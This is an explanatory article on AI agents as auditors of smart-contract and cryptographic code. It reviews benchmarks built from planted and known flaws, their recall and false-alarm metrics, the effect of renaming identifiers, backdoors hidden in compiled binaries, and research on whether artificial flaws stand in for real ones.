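# AI agents as auditors of cryptographic and smart-contract code: what tests with planted and known flaws show

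## What an audit of security-critical code looks for and how an AI auditor is scored

A security audit is a review of a program's code, usually by people who did not write it, for flaws an attacker could use. AI auditors now do part of this work. They are language models, usually run as agents with tools, that review code and report the flaws they suspect. Smart contracts and cryptographic code are demanding to audit because a single missing line can let an attacker drain a fund, obtain a key or get a false proof accepted.

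### Smart contracts

A smart contract is a program that runs on a blockchain, a shared ledger that many computers keep synchronized. On Ethereum, developers usually write the program in a language called Solidity, compile it and deploy it at a fixed address. Anyone can then send a transaction that names the contract, the function to run and its arguments, and can attach currency to it. Exchanges and lending markets built this way hold billions of dollars of users' money, as Peng, Wu and Zhou explain in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026). Because no one has to approve a transaction before the code moves the money, the first person to notice that a withdrawal function lacks a necessary condition can take funds immediately.

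According to Ethereum's developer guide, *Smart contract security*, such losses are hard to undo because developers usually cannot change a contract after deploying it, and stolen assets are hard to trace and mostly unrecoverable. A flaw can also cause losses without theft. One in the Parity wallet permanently locked up more than $300 million worth of ether, Ethereum's currency.

Some projects keep the ability to change or pause their contracts after deployment. In the proxy pattern, users call a contract that stores the balances and forwards each call to a second contract, which holds the logic and which the developers can replace. An emergency stop blocks chosen functions. Both work only if somebody has the power to use them, and an upgrade may need approvals that take longer than the attack. Aztec Connect was a bridge for private transactions on Ethereum. Its team retired it in March 2023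 and renounced the administrator keys, so nobody could repair the contract when an attacker took about 2.1 million dollars through a flaw in the proof-checking logic in June 2026, according to the security firm Halborn.

Flaws in contract code cause most hacks but only a small part of the losses. In *H1 2026 Crypto Hacks Reach Record High* (2026), the blockchain analysis firm TRM Labs counted 207 hacks in the first half of 2026, of which 125 exploited contract code. About 76% of the $972 million lost came from a much smaller group of incidents in which attackers compromised the keys and systems that control the assets, a risk that an audit of contract code does not address.

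### Cryptographic libraries, proofs and zkVMs

A cryptographic library is a set of ready-made routines for encrypting data, signing it, checking signatures and generating keys. Programmers use these routines instead of writing the mathematics themselves, so a flaw in the library reaches every program built on it. An auditor has to look for ordinary programming errors as well as cryptographic ones. In *You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto*, Blessing and Specter (2021) studied eight widely used libraries and classed only 27.2% of the vulnerabilities as cryptographic. Another 37.2% were memory-safety errors, in which a program reads or writes outside the memory set aside for it.

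A zero-knowledge proof lets one party, the prover, convince another, the verifier, that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In practice, both parties are programs. In *SoK* (Chaliasos, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2024), a typical statement is that the prover knows a secret *w* such that *f*(*x*, *w*) = *y*, where the function *f* and the input *x* are public. For example, someone withdrawing money from a privacy service can prove that they made one of the earlier deposits without revealing which one. Most blockchain projects use SNARKs, a family of proofs that are short and quick to check.

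Before anyone can prove a computation with a SNARK, a developer has to write it as a circuit, which is a set of equations, called constraints, that the values in the computation must satisfy. The prover fills in the values. The verifier never sees the secret values and relies on the constraints to rule out wrong ones. If the developer computes a value correctly but forgets to constrain it, a dishonest prover can substitute a different value.

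A zkVM, or zero-knowledge virtual machine, is a simulated processor whose runs can be proved correct. Application developers don't have to write circuits for it, because one set of constraints covers the processor's instructions and therefore any program. *ARGUZZ* (Hochrainer, Wüstholz and Christakis) divides a zkVM's work into four stages. The system compiles the program, runs it while recording every step in a trace, produces a proof from the trace, and checks the proof. The check can happen elsewhere, for instance inside a smart contract, which then accepts the result of a long computation without repeating it.

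*Getting the bugs out of SNARKs*, written by the computer scientist Justin Thaler for a16z crypto, put the zkVM Jolt at up to 34,000 lines of Rust and its rival RISC Zero at over 100,000, plus almost 200,000 lines of C++. Most of this code is the prover. Security depends only on the verifier, which is much smaller but still has many thousands of lines.

Even a flawless verifier offers little protection if the mathematics it relies on is weak. In December 2026, the Ethereum Foundation warned that today's computers can attack a cryptographic system used by the privacy service Tornado Cash, as Abrams reported in *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak* (2026). The warning concerned an elliptic curve, BN254, rather than a coding error, so checking the code against its design would not have found the problem. Tornado Cash's contracts cannot be changed, and the Foundation told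 users to withdraw their funds, which then totaled about $491 million according to White's *Assume it's cooked*.

### Crashes, logic errors, soundness bugs and completeness bugs

An invented example shows how the errors differ. Suppose a smart contract pays a reward to anyone who proves that a given number is composite, meaning it is the product of two smaller whole numbers. The prover sends two positive whole numbers as factors. The verifier should check that they multiply to the given number and that each is greater than 1. (A zero-knowledge version would hide the factors but need the same checks.) The programmer forgets the second check.

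The verifier passes every test. It accepts 3 and 5 as proof that 15 is composite, accepts 7 and 13 for 91, and rejects a deliberately bad proof, 3 and 6 for 15. But it also accepts 1 and 13 as proof that 13, a prime, is composite, so a prover can collect the reward for a false claim.

That is a soundness bug, a flaw that lets a proof system accept a false statement. A completeness bug makes a proof system reject a true one. For example, if the programmer had required the two factors to differ, the verifier would have rejected 3 and 3 as a proof for 9. In a crash, the program stops with an error, perhaps because a message held one factor instead of two. A logic error leaves the program running but doing the wrong thing, as when the contract pays the reward twice for the same number. Soundness and completeness bugs are usually logic errors in a proof system, but Hochrainer and colleagues also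 count it as a completeness bug when a zkVM crashes on a valid program.

Soundness bugs survive testing because developers test with their own prover, which follows the protocol. OtterSec's *Unfaithful Claims* (2026) makes this point. The security firm found the same omission in six proof systems, including Jolt. Each verifier derives its supposedly random challenges by hashing the data exchanged so far, but in all six the hash left out some values that mattered to the final check. Unit and integration tests never revealed the omission, and random testing is unlikely to, because a random change to a proof almost never produces a forgery that the verifier accepts. The maintainers have since fixed all six systems, each with one or two lines of code.

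Hochrainer and colleagues got around the problem by building a tool that imitates a dishonest prover. They used it to find that RISC Zero would accept a proof that 7 divided by 5 leaves remainder 0, because the constraint system lacked a check on instructions that use three registers. The developers rated the flaw critical and paid a $50,000 bounty. RISC Zero had already been through security audits and was in production use.

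The proportion of each kind of bug in a study depends on how the bugs were found. Chaliasos and colleagues collected 141 known flaws in SNARK systems, mostly from audit reports, and found that 124 broke soundness, 14 broke completeness and 3 leaked secret information. Hochrainer and colleagues' tool found eleven bugs in zkVMs, eight of which broke completeness. The Chaliasos survey drew on the critical and high-impact findings of its audit reports, which would favour soundness bugs, so its count of 124 better reflects what auditors report as serious than how common soundness errors are in such code.

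In 2024 the survey reported no publicly disclosed attack by criminals on a SNARK system, but there has been at least one since. In the theft described in Rekt's *Aztec Bridge*, a circuit used what should have been the same value in two places but never required the two copies to be equal, and the contract paid out 1,158 ether against a deposit of zero.

### How a human audit runs

A project that wants an audit hires a security firm or opens the code to a contest in which independent auditors compete to find flaws within a set period. The client and the firm agree on the scope, which is the set of files and the version to be audited, and on the time, which runs from a few days for one small contract to several weeks for a large system. The auditors read the code by hand, usually with the help of automated tools, and write a report. The developers then fix the flaws, and the better firms check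 the fixes.

Qasse, Hamdaqa and Hjálmtýsson (2026), in *Do We Agree on What an "Audit" Is?*, read 160 smart-contract audit reports from 26 firms. All described the findings in detail, 90% stated a scope, and 72% recorded whether the developers had dealt with each finding. Almost none identified the exact version of the code. Scope matters because a flaw outside it goes unreported. Team Finance lost about 14.5 million dollars in 2022 through a function its developers had added after the audit.

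Each finding carries a severity rating. Most firms use Low, Medium and High, often with Critical above and Informational below. The rating usually combines the harm a flaw could do with the likelihood that someone exploits it. However, only 26% of the reports defined their levels, and one firm can rate a flaw Low that another would rate High. An early audit of Uranium Finance rated an arithmetic error low. The team later recognised it as critical, but an attacker took about 50 million dollars before the corrected version went live. If a test for AI auditors is built from such reports and keeps only the findings rated High, its selection of flaws depends on each firm's own standard for that rating.

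### The AI auditor and its score

An AI auditor gets the same material as a human auditor, a repository of code and perhaps some documentation, and also produces a list of findings. A language model reads the material and reasons about it, using tools to open and search files, compile the code and run tests. The scaffold is the software around the model that provides these tools, splits up the work and filters the model's output. A simple scaffold lets one model explore the repository and report possible flaws. A more elaborate one might assign a separate run to each file and have another run try to refute each possible flaw.

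An AI auditor's score depends on the scaffold as well as the model. Peng and colleagues ran three models in Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and the open-source OpenCode. In five of six comparisons, models scored higher in OpenCode than in the vendors' scaffolds, by 1.7 to 5 percentage points, which was enough to move a model several places in the ranking.

To produce a score, a tester compares the findings with an answer key, the list of flaws that the auditor ought to have reported. Take a key with 10 flaws. The AI auditor files 20 reports, of which 6 are correct, each describing a different flaw in the key. Recall is the share of the flaws in the answer key that the auditor reports:

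recall = 6 / 10 = 60%

Precision is the share of the auditor's reports that are real flaws:

precision = 6 / 20 = 30%

The auditor has missed 4 flaws, and the other 14 reports are false alarms, reported flaws that are not flaws at all.

Recall and precision are each easy to inflate alone. An auditor that flagged every function as suspicious would come close to 100% recall but be useless. One that reported only the flaw it was most confident about might reach 100% precision but only 10% recall. Precision also falls when real flaws are rare in the code under review. Yet many published scores measure only recall. Peng and colleagues note that current smart-contract benchmarks, including their own, do not penalise false alarms.

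The answer key can be wrong. If 2 of the 14 apparent false alarms are real flaws missing from the key, the same audit has a precision of 8 / 20, or 40%, and a recall over the 12 flaws now known of 8 / 12, or about 67%. Scoring also requires deciding whether a report and an entry in the key describe the same flaw, since two people rarely word a finding alike. EVMbench, a smart-contract benchmark from OpenAI, the investment firm Paradigm and OtterSec, uses a second language model to decide this. Peng and colleagues tested this step with three judge models and found it 99.2% accurate.

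### Where the answers come from

Testers can establish the right answers in four ways. First, they can have an expert or a program plant flaws in the code. This measures recall on flaws of the planted kind, and the testers know exactly where those flaws are. Second, they can use known flaws, which are real ones already documented in an audit report, a fix or an incident record. These measure recall on mistakes that developers made and somebody caught, provided that the model did not see the answers in training. Third, they can run the AI auditor on code that a human team has also audited, and withhold the human report until the end. Comparing the two sets of findings measures how far the AI auditor's overlap with those of professionals. Fourth, they can send new findings to the code's maintainers and wait for a verdict. This measures precision on deployed software but not recall, because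 nobody knows how many flaws remain.

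## Experiments with flaws planted on purpose

The most direct test of whether AI auditors catch the errors that matter most in cryptographic code would be to plant soundness bugs in a real library or proof system and count how many the auditors report. Nobody appears to have published that experiment, and the closest studies each lack part of it. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) tested language models on historical logic bugs, not planted ones. *Can AI Agents Find Flaws in Cryptographic Proofs?* (Mai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI auditor that earns credit for finding reference flaws, but it reads written security proofs, the mathematical arguments that a cryptographic scheme is safe, rather than code. CryptoScope, which uses a language model to look for cryptographic errors in code, has a test set that is only partly artificial.

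The published experiments with planted flaws used smart contracts and compiled network software, so their evidence about cryptographic code is indirect. Most of the planted flaws are also of well-known types and may differ from the ones developers introduce by accident.

### Planting flaws in smart contracts

The simplest way to plant a flaw is to write it by hand. Susan, Arusoaie and Lucanu (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-Based Static Analysis for Secure Smart Contract Development*, used a collection of Solidity examples that two of them had built earlier. Each example pairs a contract containing a particular flaw with a nearly identical one that lacks it. A pair might be a withdrawal function that never checks who is calling it and the same function with the check in place. An auditor that flags every withdrawal function catches the flawed contract but also raises a false alarm on the sound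 one, so flagging everything gives it no advantage.

The full collection has 208 contracts and 52 types of defect. The researchers dropped three types that their grading program often misclassified, which left 88 flawed contracts and 88 sound ones.

Gulamov's *CTFBench* uses a series of small contracts, each with exactly one planted flaw, and a separate set of contracts with no flaws to count false alarms. In describing it, Gulamov does not say how many contracts there are or who wrote the flaws.

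Writing flaws by hand is slow, and Migliaccio, Natella and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Vulnerability Injection in Smart Contracts Using Large Language Models*, tested whether language models could do the work. They started with 14 real contracts in which static analyzers had found no serious flaw. (A static analyzer is a program that checks code for problems without running it.) They also took 49 types of flaw from a published catalogue. One language model then judged whether a small edit could introduce each type of flaw into each contract. Because its answers varied, the researchers asked several times and computed a score:

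score = (number of "yes" answers / number of times asked) × 100

Combinations that scored above a threshold went to a second model, which made the edit. It could change only one function, could not add functions or variables, and had to preserve the contract's overall logic. The researchers then checked each altered contract in four steps. The contract had to compile and run, the edit had to follow these rules, the contract had to still do its job, and a person had to confirm that the intended flaw was there.

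The models produced nearly 1,000 altered contracts, of which only 32, covering 25 types of flaw, passed the checks. The paper gives a survival rate of 16.58%, which implies that only about 193 candidates were left after the researchers removed duplicates. Candidates most often failed the check that the contract still did its job. Those that passed were mostly simple contracts, with flaws that follow a recognisable pattern in a small piece of code. A test set made this way therefore leans towards flaws that are easy to describe, which are probably also easier to find.

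Migliaccio and colleagues used the 32 contracts to test three static analyzers. The tools caught different flaws and missed some even when their results were combined. They also could not process several contracts written in old versions of Solidity. The study did not test AI auditors, so it shows that automated planting can work but gives no recall or false-alarm rate for a language model. Anyone who reused the method to test AI auditors would first have to remove the comments that the second model was required to add, which identify the flaw on each changed line.

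### Measuring detection and false alarms

CTFBench gives each auditor two scores:

detection rate = planted flaws found / planted flaws

overreporting index = false alarms on flawless contracts / lines of code in those contracts

In an invented example, an auditor finds the flaw in 30 of 40 contracts and files 20 reports on 2,000 lines of flawless code. Its detection rate is 75% and its overreporting index is 0.01, or one false alarm per 100 lines. At that rate, it would raise about 50 false alarms on a project of 5,000 lines.

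The detection rate is recall on the planted flaws. Unlike precision, the overreporting index shows how many false alarms to expect from a given amount of code, and it does not change merely because flaws are rare. However, it ignores false alarms in the flawed contracts, and it depends on the flawless contracts really being flawless, which is easier to ensure for small contracts.

Gulamov plots each auditor as a point, with one score on each axis. An auditor that finds more flaws and raises fewer false alarms than another is better. Otherwise the choice depends on the use. A team checking a critical contract might accept many false alarms to find a few more real flaws. If an auditor rarely reports anything, its finding no flaws is little evidence that the code is safe.

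DeepSeek R1, a language model, reads each auditor's report with a short description of the planted flaw and gives a yes-or-no answer on whether the report identifies the flaw. It grades each report three times, and the benchmark averages the results. Averaging reduces the effect of inconsistent grading, but it doesn't address inconsistency in the auditor, which may find a flaw in one run and miss it in the next. Gulamov plots the auditors' results on a chart but doesn't give the underlying figures, so CTFBench's metrics are more useful than its findings.

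Susan and colleagues measured false alarms by the contract instead of by the line. Their false-positive rate is the share of sound contracts in which an auditor reports the very flaw that the contract lacks. They combined it with recall in a single score:

balanced accuracy = (recall + (1 − false-positive rate)) / 2

An auditor that flags every contract scores 0.5, as does one that flags none or flags them at random. A perfect auditor scores 1.

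### Names that give the flaw away

The paired contracts were written to test conventional tools, so the file or function name often identified the flaw. This weakened the test for language models, which read such names, whereas static analyzers usually ignore them. Susan and colleagues therefore ran the test on the original code and again after renaming the contracts, functions, parameters and variables.

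The researchers tested 15 models from DeepSeek, Mistral, xAI, OpenAI and Alibaba. Three of the models ran both through an online service and as compressed copies on a laptop, making 18 configurations in all. Each model received one contract in a single prompt and had no tools. In some runs, the prompt also asked for a structured, step-by-step analysis or included a report from Slither, a widely used static analyzer. The averages over the 18 configurations were as follows.

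| Code and prompt | Recall | False-positive rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original names, plain prompt | 52% | 29% | 0.62 |
| Renamed, plain prompt | 31% | 23% | 0.54 |
| Renamed, step-by-step prompt | 23% | 16% | 0.53 |
| Renamed, plain prompt with Slither report | 38% | 24% | 0.57 |
| Renamed, step-by-step prompt with Slither report | 29% | 14% | 0.58 |

Renaming reduced recall for every model. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast in reasoning mode, the strongest model on the original code, caught 60 of the 88 flaws there and wrongly flagged 21 of the 88 sound contracts. After the renaming, it caught 38 and wrongly flagged 24. On the renamed code, no configuration scored above 0.58 with the plain prompt, not far from the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

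Susan and colleagues conclude that the models rely on wording rather than reasoning about what the code does. That is probably part of the explanation, but renaming can also remove legitimate information. Human auditors use names to work out what a function is for, and they would also do worse with uninformative names. Real code usually has names that describe its purpose and almost never has names that reveal its flaws, so neither version of the test matches normal working conditions. The result still matters to anyone who plants flaws, because a telling name or a leftover comment can raise recall by 20 percentage points, and a reader who sees only the final score could not tell.

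The effect of the step-by-step prompt is harder to interpret. Recall and false alarms both fell, which Susan and colleagues attribute to more careful reasoning that filters out weak findings. But the prompt also told the models to report only realistic risks to funds, availability or administrative control, while the answer key includes wasteful loops, dead code and outdated compiler versions. A model that followed the instruction would omit many of these and lose recall. Formatting also affected the scores. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b found only 7 of the 88 flaws with this prompt, but 136 of its 176 answers did not follow the required format.

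Adding Slither's report improved the scores, partly because the models repeated its findings. With the plain prompt, adding the report raised the number of findings that matched Slither's by 354% for one version of Alibaba's Qwen3 30B. With the report and the step-by-step prompt, the same model flagged 17 of the flawed contracts and none of the sound ones, which is perfect precision at 19% recall, though Slither's report accounts for part of that result. The step-by-step prompt told models to try to disprove Slither's findings, but many produced plausible justifications for them instead, and an AI auditor that defers to its tools in this way adds little as a second opinion.

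The false-positive rates understate how much a developer would have to read, because the grading counted a report only if it described the flaw that the pair was built around. In the renamed test with the plain prompt, Grok 4.1 Fast without reasoning filed 871 reports on 176 contracts, or about five per contract. The tally included 38 detections and 28 false alarms but left out most of the other reports, whether they were right or wrong. The automatic grader agreed with human classification 92% of the time, and Susan and colleagues believe its most common error was to overlook correct findings that a model had worded unusually.

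The absolute scores are a poor guide to how well current AI auditors perform. The researchers excluded any model that cost more than $5 per million tokens, which ruled out flagship models such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The models they included could not open other files, compile the code or run tests.

### Backdoors in compiled programs

BinaryAudit tested stronger models, with a full set of tools, on a harder kind of code. The software company Quesma created it with the reverse engineer Michał Kowalczyk. In *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries and asked AI + Ghidra*, Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues (2026) describe planting backdoors, hidden features that give an attacker access, in four open-source network programs: the web server lighttpd, the DNS and DHCP server dnsmasq, the remote-login server Dropbear and the load balancer Sozu. One backdoor made the web server run commands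 that arrived in an undocumented part of a web request.

The AI auditors received only the compiled program, not the source code. Most of the variable and function names and the original structure had been lost in compilation. The auditors could use Ghidra, which translates processor instructions back into rough C code, and Radare2, a similar tool. In most tasks, an auditor had to decide whether the program contained a backdoor and, if so, give the address of the function that held it, so a lucky guess was unlikely to count as a detection.

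Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest success rate on the backdoor tasks in the original test, at 49%. Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 44% and Claude Opus 4.5 reached 37%. Grabowski and colleagues judged that a skilled human could spot the backdoors relatively easily, although they did not report a test with human analysts. On clean programs, the models falsely reported backdoors or other problems 28% of the time.

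Some failures came from poor searching. The programs often contain hundreds or thousands of functions, while a backdoor may take up only a dozen lines. Models often searched for obvious keywords or examined functions at random instead of starting with the code that handles data from outside. Some used up their context window on harmless libraries.

Other failures were errors of judgement. In dnsmasq, the testers had added seven lines that took a command from a network message and ran it. Claude Opus 4.6 found the right function and saw that it ran a command, but dismissed this as dnsmasq's normal script feature without checking where the command came from. In the web server, Claude Opus 4.5 found that one library used a function for running commands, traced it back to the code that called it, and identified the backdoor within five minutes.

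False alarms could be just as detailed as correct findings. Gemini 3 Pro reported that one of the servers would run a command placed in a particular setting, and cited specific functions and memory locations as evidence. The source code showed that the server read the setting only as a number.

The 28% figure is an average over models that behaved very differently. Quesma's *sozu-backdoor-detect-negative2* lists results for 14 models on one clean copy of Sozu, and 11 of them passed every run. Claude Opus 4.5 passed a third of its runs, and Kimi K2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 never passed. Claude Opus 4.6 was one of the 11, and according to Quesma's *claude-opus-4.6* it also passed every run on at least three other clean programs. Its overall success rate on the same page is 65%, which is higher than 49% because it covers all 33 tasks, including clean programs and simple exercises in using the tools.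 Its 98 runs cost about $420 in total and took an average of 45 minutes each.

The public leaderboard, Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?*, now covers 26 models, but the best score is still 49%. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview has matched it, with a false-alarm rate of 17%. OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex found 46% of the backdoors at its highest reasoning setting and raised no false alarms, so a high detection rate does not have to come with many false alarms. Without that setting, it scored 9%. The leaderboard's timeline of record scores ends with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, so 49% reflects the models of early 2026, not those available at the end of the year.

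Grabowski and colleagues want a practical detector to raise a false alarm on fewer than 0.001% of clean programs, or one in 100,000, because almost all software is free of backdoors. If 100 out of 100,000 programs contained a backdoor, an auditor with Gemini 3.1 Pro's scores would find 49 of them and also flag nearly 17,000 clean programs. With only 33 tasks, the benchmark can reveal a false-alarm rate as high as 17%, but even a result of zero false alarms would not show that the rate is below 0.001%.

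Grabowski and colleagues left programs written in Go out of the benchmark because the free tools could not translate them properly, although a commercial tool could. In one group of tasks, the auditor received three programs and only had to pick out the ones with backdoors. The team expected these tasks to be easier, but they were not.

BinaryAudit is harder than an audit of cryptographic code in one way and easier in another. Auditors of a cryptographic library or a zkVM usually have the source code, with its names, comments and structure, and often a specification to compare it with. That should make their work easier than reading translated machine code. But a backdoor of the kind planted in BinaryAudit is an extra feature, and it often leaves a trace, such as a call to a function that runs commands. A soundness bug is often an omission, like the value left out of a hash in the six proof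 systems that OtterSec examined. A keyword search cannot find a missing check, so the auditor has to work out what the code ought to require and notice that it does not. Success on BinaryAudit therefore gives little indication of how many soundness bugs the same model would find.

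## Whether planted flaws stand in for real ones

A score on planted flaws matters only if it predicts how many real flaws the auditor would find. Software engineers faced this problem long before AI auditors existed, when they planted flaws to evaluate test suites (collections of checks that developers run on a program) and fuzzers (tools that feed a program altered inputs and watch for crashes). Their results give good reasons for planting flaws, but also show that an auditor can find most planted flaws and still miss the real ones.

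### The case for planting

The main advantage of planted flaws is that testers have a full list of them and can count how many an auditor misses. With real flaws, that number is unknown, and collecting documented ones is slow. Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, began with 1,179 code changes that the developers of five Java programs had marked as fixes. They could reproduce the flaw and separate its fix from unrelated changes in only 357 cases. Dolan-Gavitt, Hulin and colleagues (2016) report in *LAVA* that an earlier team needed about six months to assemble 14 well-documented flaws.

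The LAVA system plants memory errors in C programs and needs about 15 seconds per error in a program of over 10,000 lines. It runs the program on a sample input and tracks each input byte to find those that the program reads but hardly uses. It then picks a later point where the program accesses memory and adds code that corrupts the access if those bytes hold a particular value. Ordinary inputs almost never contain that value, so the program otherwise behaves as before. Each planted flaw comes with an input that triggers it, which proves that the flaw exists.

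Planting flaws also lets the tester control how hard they are to find. Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues planted 69 flaws, each in its own copy of one program, and in most of them varied how many of about 4.3 billion possible values would trigger the flaw. A fuzzer with five hours per flaw found none of the 22 flaws with 128 or fewer triggering values, 9% of those with about 16,000, and 79% of those with about two million. A second tool, which works out mathematically what input would reach a given line, showed no such pattern. Experiments like this show why a tool fails, which is hard to learn from an assortment of real flaws.

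A newly planted flaw cannot be in a model's training data, though it loses this advantage once the tester publishes it. *LAVA* raised the concern that toolmakers would tune their products to published flaws, and *Large-Scale Automated Vulnerability Addition and the Search for Truth* (2016) proposed a service that would supply code with newly planted flaws on demand and grade the results automatically. The concern is greater with language models, which may have been trained on the audit reports that a benchmark takes its known flaws from.

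### Estimating how many real flaws remain

Planted flaws can also help to estimate how many real flaws an audit has left behind, a method called error seeding. A tester plants *S* flaws, and the auditor finds *s* of them along with *n* real ones. If the auditor finds real flaws at the same rate as planted ones, then

estimated number of real flaws = *n* × *S* / *s*

Suppose the tester plants 20 flaws, and the auditor finds 12 of them and 9 real ones. The estimate is 9 × 20 / 12 = 15 real flaws, of which 6 are still unfound.

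Suppose that real flaws are half as easy to find as planted ones. The auditor found 60% of the planted flaws, so it would have found 30% of the real ones. The nine real flaws it found would then be 30% of 30, which leaves 21 in the code instead of 6. In general, if real flaws are *r* times as easy to find as planted ones, the estimated total number of real flaws becomes *n* × *S* / (*r* × *s*).

| Ease of finding real flaws, relative to planted ones (*r*) | Share of real flaws found | Estimated real flaws | Left in the code |
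|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 90% | 10 | 1 |
| 1 | 60% | 15 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 30% | 30 | 21 |
| 0.25 | 15% | 60 | 51 |

The auditor's findings are the same in every row. We can't determine *r* from the audit, so the estimate depends entirely on an outside assumption about difficulty.

An average value of *r* would not always be enough either. An auditor might always find missing permission checks and never find arithmetic errors. If every planted flaw were a missing permission check, it would find them all, and the formula would give an estimate of zero remaining flaws however many arithmetic errors the code contained. This risk applies to smart contracts because the automated injection described earlier worked best for missing checks. Migliaccio and colleagues warn against using their contracts to judge how well a tool finds other kinds of flaw.

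Even when planted and real flaws are equally hard to find, the estimate has two smaller problems. Finding 12 of only 20 planted flaws is compatible with a true detection rate of anywhere from about 39% to 78%, which would put the total number of real flaws between about 12 and 23. Someone also has to confirm that the nine other reported flaws are real. If three of them are false alarms, the estimate drops from 15 to 10.

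### How artificial flaws compared with real ones

Most research on this question concerns mutants, which are copies of a program that each contain one small mechanical change, such as a replaced constant, a swapped operator, a reversed condition or a deleted statement.

An early comparison found mutants about as hard to detect as real flaws. In *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?*, Andrews, Briand and Labiche (2005) studied a European Space Agency program with 38 real flaws and seven much smaller programs with hand-planted flaws. For each program, they drew 5,000 random test suites of 100 tests. On the space program, the average suite caught 75% of the mutants and 77% of the real flaws. On the small programs, the average suite caught 90% to 99% of the mutants but only 63% to 93% of the hand-planted flaws.

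Andrews and colleagues concluded that mutants are about as hard to detect as real flaws, and that hand-planted flaws are harder. The collection's builders had thrown out about 38% of the proposed hand-planted flaws because too many tests caught them. In an error-seeding estimate, flaws selected this way would make a program look worse than it is. But the evidence is thin, because only one program had real flaws and it had no hand-planted ones, so Andrews and colleagues had to compare the two kinds across programs of very different sizes.

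Just and colleagues had more data, with 357 real flaws and 230,000 mutants. For each real flaw, they checked whether the test developers had written to expose it also caught mutants that the older tests had missed. It did for 73% of the flaws. Of the other 95, 32 would have needed a stronger or new type of mechanical change, and the researchers saw no obvious change that could imitate the remaining 63. In 37 of those 63, the algorithm itself was wrong. Others involved numerical errors, such as multiplying two numbers to check whether either was zero, which can fail if the product overflows. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) also raises the concern that mutants overrepresent simple slips and underrepresent algorithmic mistakes.

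Deleting a statement was among the changes that most often matched real flaws. Because soundness bugs are often omissions, this is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants to plant them.

The 73% figure is the share of real flaws that have some artificial counterpart, not the share of mutants that resemble real flaws. *How Closely are Common Mutation Operators Coupled to Real Faults* compared 32,002 mutants with 144 real flaws by looking at which tests failed and why, and found a strong match for only 9.92% of the mutants. A mutant picked at random therefore probably doesn't closely match a real flaw.

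Artificial flaws may also be unreliable for comparing methods. In *Using Controlled Numbers of Real Faults and Mutants*, Paterson, Kapfhammer and Fraser studied techniques for ordering a program's tests so that the useful ones run first. According to *Assessing Test Case Prioritization on Real Faults and Mutants* (2018), they tried single and multiple flaws, both real and artificial, and concluded that artificial flaws, called mutants, may not be an effective substitute for real ones.

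The gap between finding planted flaws and finding real ones was widest in fuzzing. Bundt, Fasano and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs*, ran eight fuzzers on 20 programs with planted flaws, using more than 83 years of processor time. In 16 of the programs, the fuzzers together found 828 of 978 planted flaws. The same software contained at least 50 publicly reported real flaws, and the fuzzers found none of them.

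The comparison was not entirely fair, because the experiment did not use a memory-error detector and most of the real flaws would have gone unnoticed without one. In one program, all 17 real flaws with known triggering inputs also required command-line settings different from those in the test. But location mattered too. In three programs, 172 of 204 planted flaws were no more than one step away from code that fuzzers typically reached within an hour, while two real flaws in one of these programs lay behind at least two further functions. LAVA plants flaws along a path that a sample input has already taken, so its flaws tend to be close to code that is often run.

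Bundt and colleagues also point out that other people had already tested these programs heavily, so the easy flaws were probably gone. The same applies to a cryptographic library that has been through several audits. Earlier reviewers missed any real flaw that is still in it, but they never had a chance to find a newly planted one.

Planted flaws were therefore harder to detect than real ones in one study and easier in another, depending on how people chose them and how much testing the program had already had. No standard correction would suit both cases. All of these studies measured tests and tools that execute code. An AI auditor mostly reads code, so a flaw's distance from frequently executed code may matter less and its resemblance to textbook examples may matter more. The findings also can't be assumed to hold for other kinds of software. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants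 in Deep Learning* (2025) found that nobody had yet checked systematically whether mutants resemble real flaws in deep-learning programs.

### Other ways a test can mislead

Even a realistic flaw is a poor test if planting it leaves a trace. Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues planted 2,265 flaws in four small utilities, and the two tools they tried found only 41. Three years later, *A Feature-Oriented Corpus for Understanding, Evaluating and Improving Fuzz Testing* (2019) reported that techniques based on a simple pattern could find all of them. The code for each flaw compared part of the input with a fixed number visible in the program. Bundt and colleagues tested the fuzzer AFL on a later set of 861 planted flaws. In 24-hour runs, it found 15. When they also gave it a list of the constants in each program, it found 655. Such a list would help much less with real flaws, which seldom depend on one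 fixed value.

A language model could notice other traces, such as machine-generated variable names or code unconnected to its surroundings. SolidiFI, an older tool for planting flaws in smart contracts, pastes in self-contained functions. When Migliaccio and colleagues ran it on three contracts, it added 110 snippets and left the original code paths untouched. An auditor could learn to spot the unused functions without understanding what is wrong with them.

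The task itself can reveal that a flaw is present. If an auditor knows that a contract contains exactly one, as in CTFBench's flawed set, it can rank the suspicious lines and report the top one. In an ordinary audit, it must also decide whether that line is actually flawed. An auditor that always reports its top suspicion, and is right in 80% of flawed contracts, would look excellent on such a test but raise a false alarm on every sound contract. Adding sound contracts to the test exposes this problem only if the auditor cannot tell which group a contract belongs to.

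Putting one flaw in each file also lets the auditor stop as soon as it finds something convincing. On a real project with several flaws, an auditor that stopped there would miss the rest. Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues suspected that single flaws disadvantage tools designed to work for a long time on one program with many flaws. But crowding flaws together distorted the results in another way. The team put 2,136 flaws into one small program, many at the same locations. One tool they tested could find only one flaw per location and found 18 in all, so its score depended partly on how LAVA had grouped the flaws.

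An auditor can also be penalized for reporting a real flaw that is missing from the answer key, and planting flaws can accidentally create others of this kind. LAVA sometimes introduced unintended memory errors, and Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues had to remove them and repeat some runs because the tools under test had found them. If a tool produces an input that triggers the flaw, the tester can run it to check whether the flaw is real. For tools that only point to a suspicious line, the researchers could think of no way to measure false alarms without extensive manual work. The same problem applies to an AI auditor that files a written finding without a reproducer.

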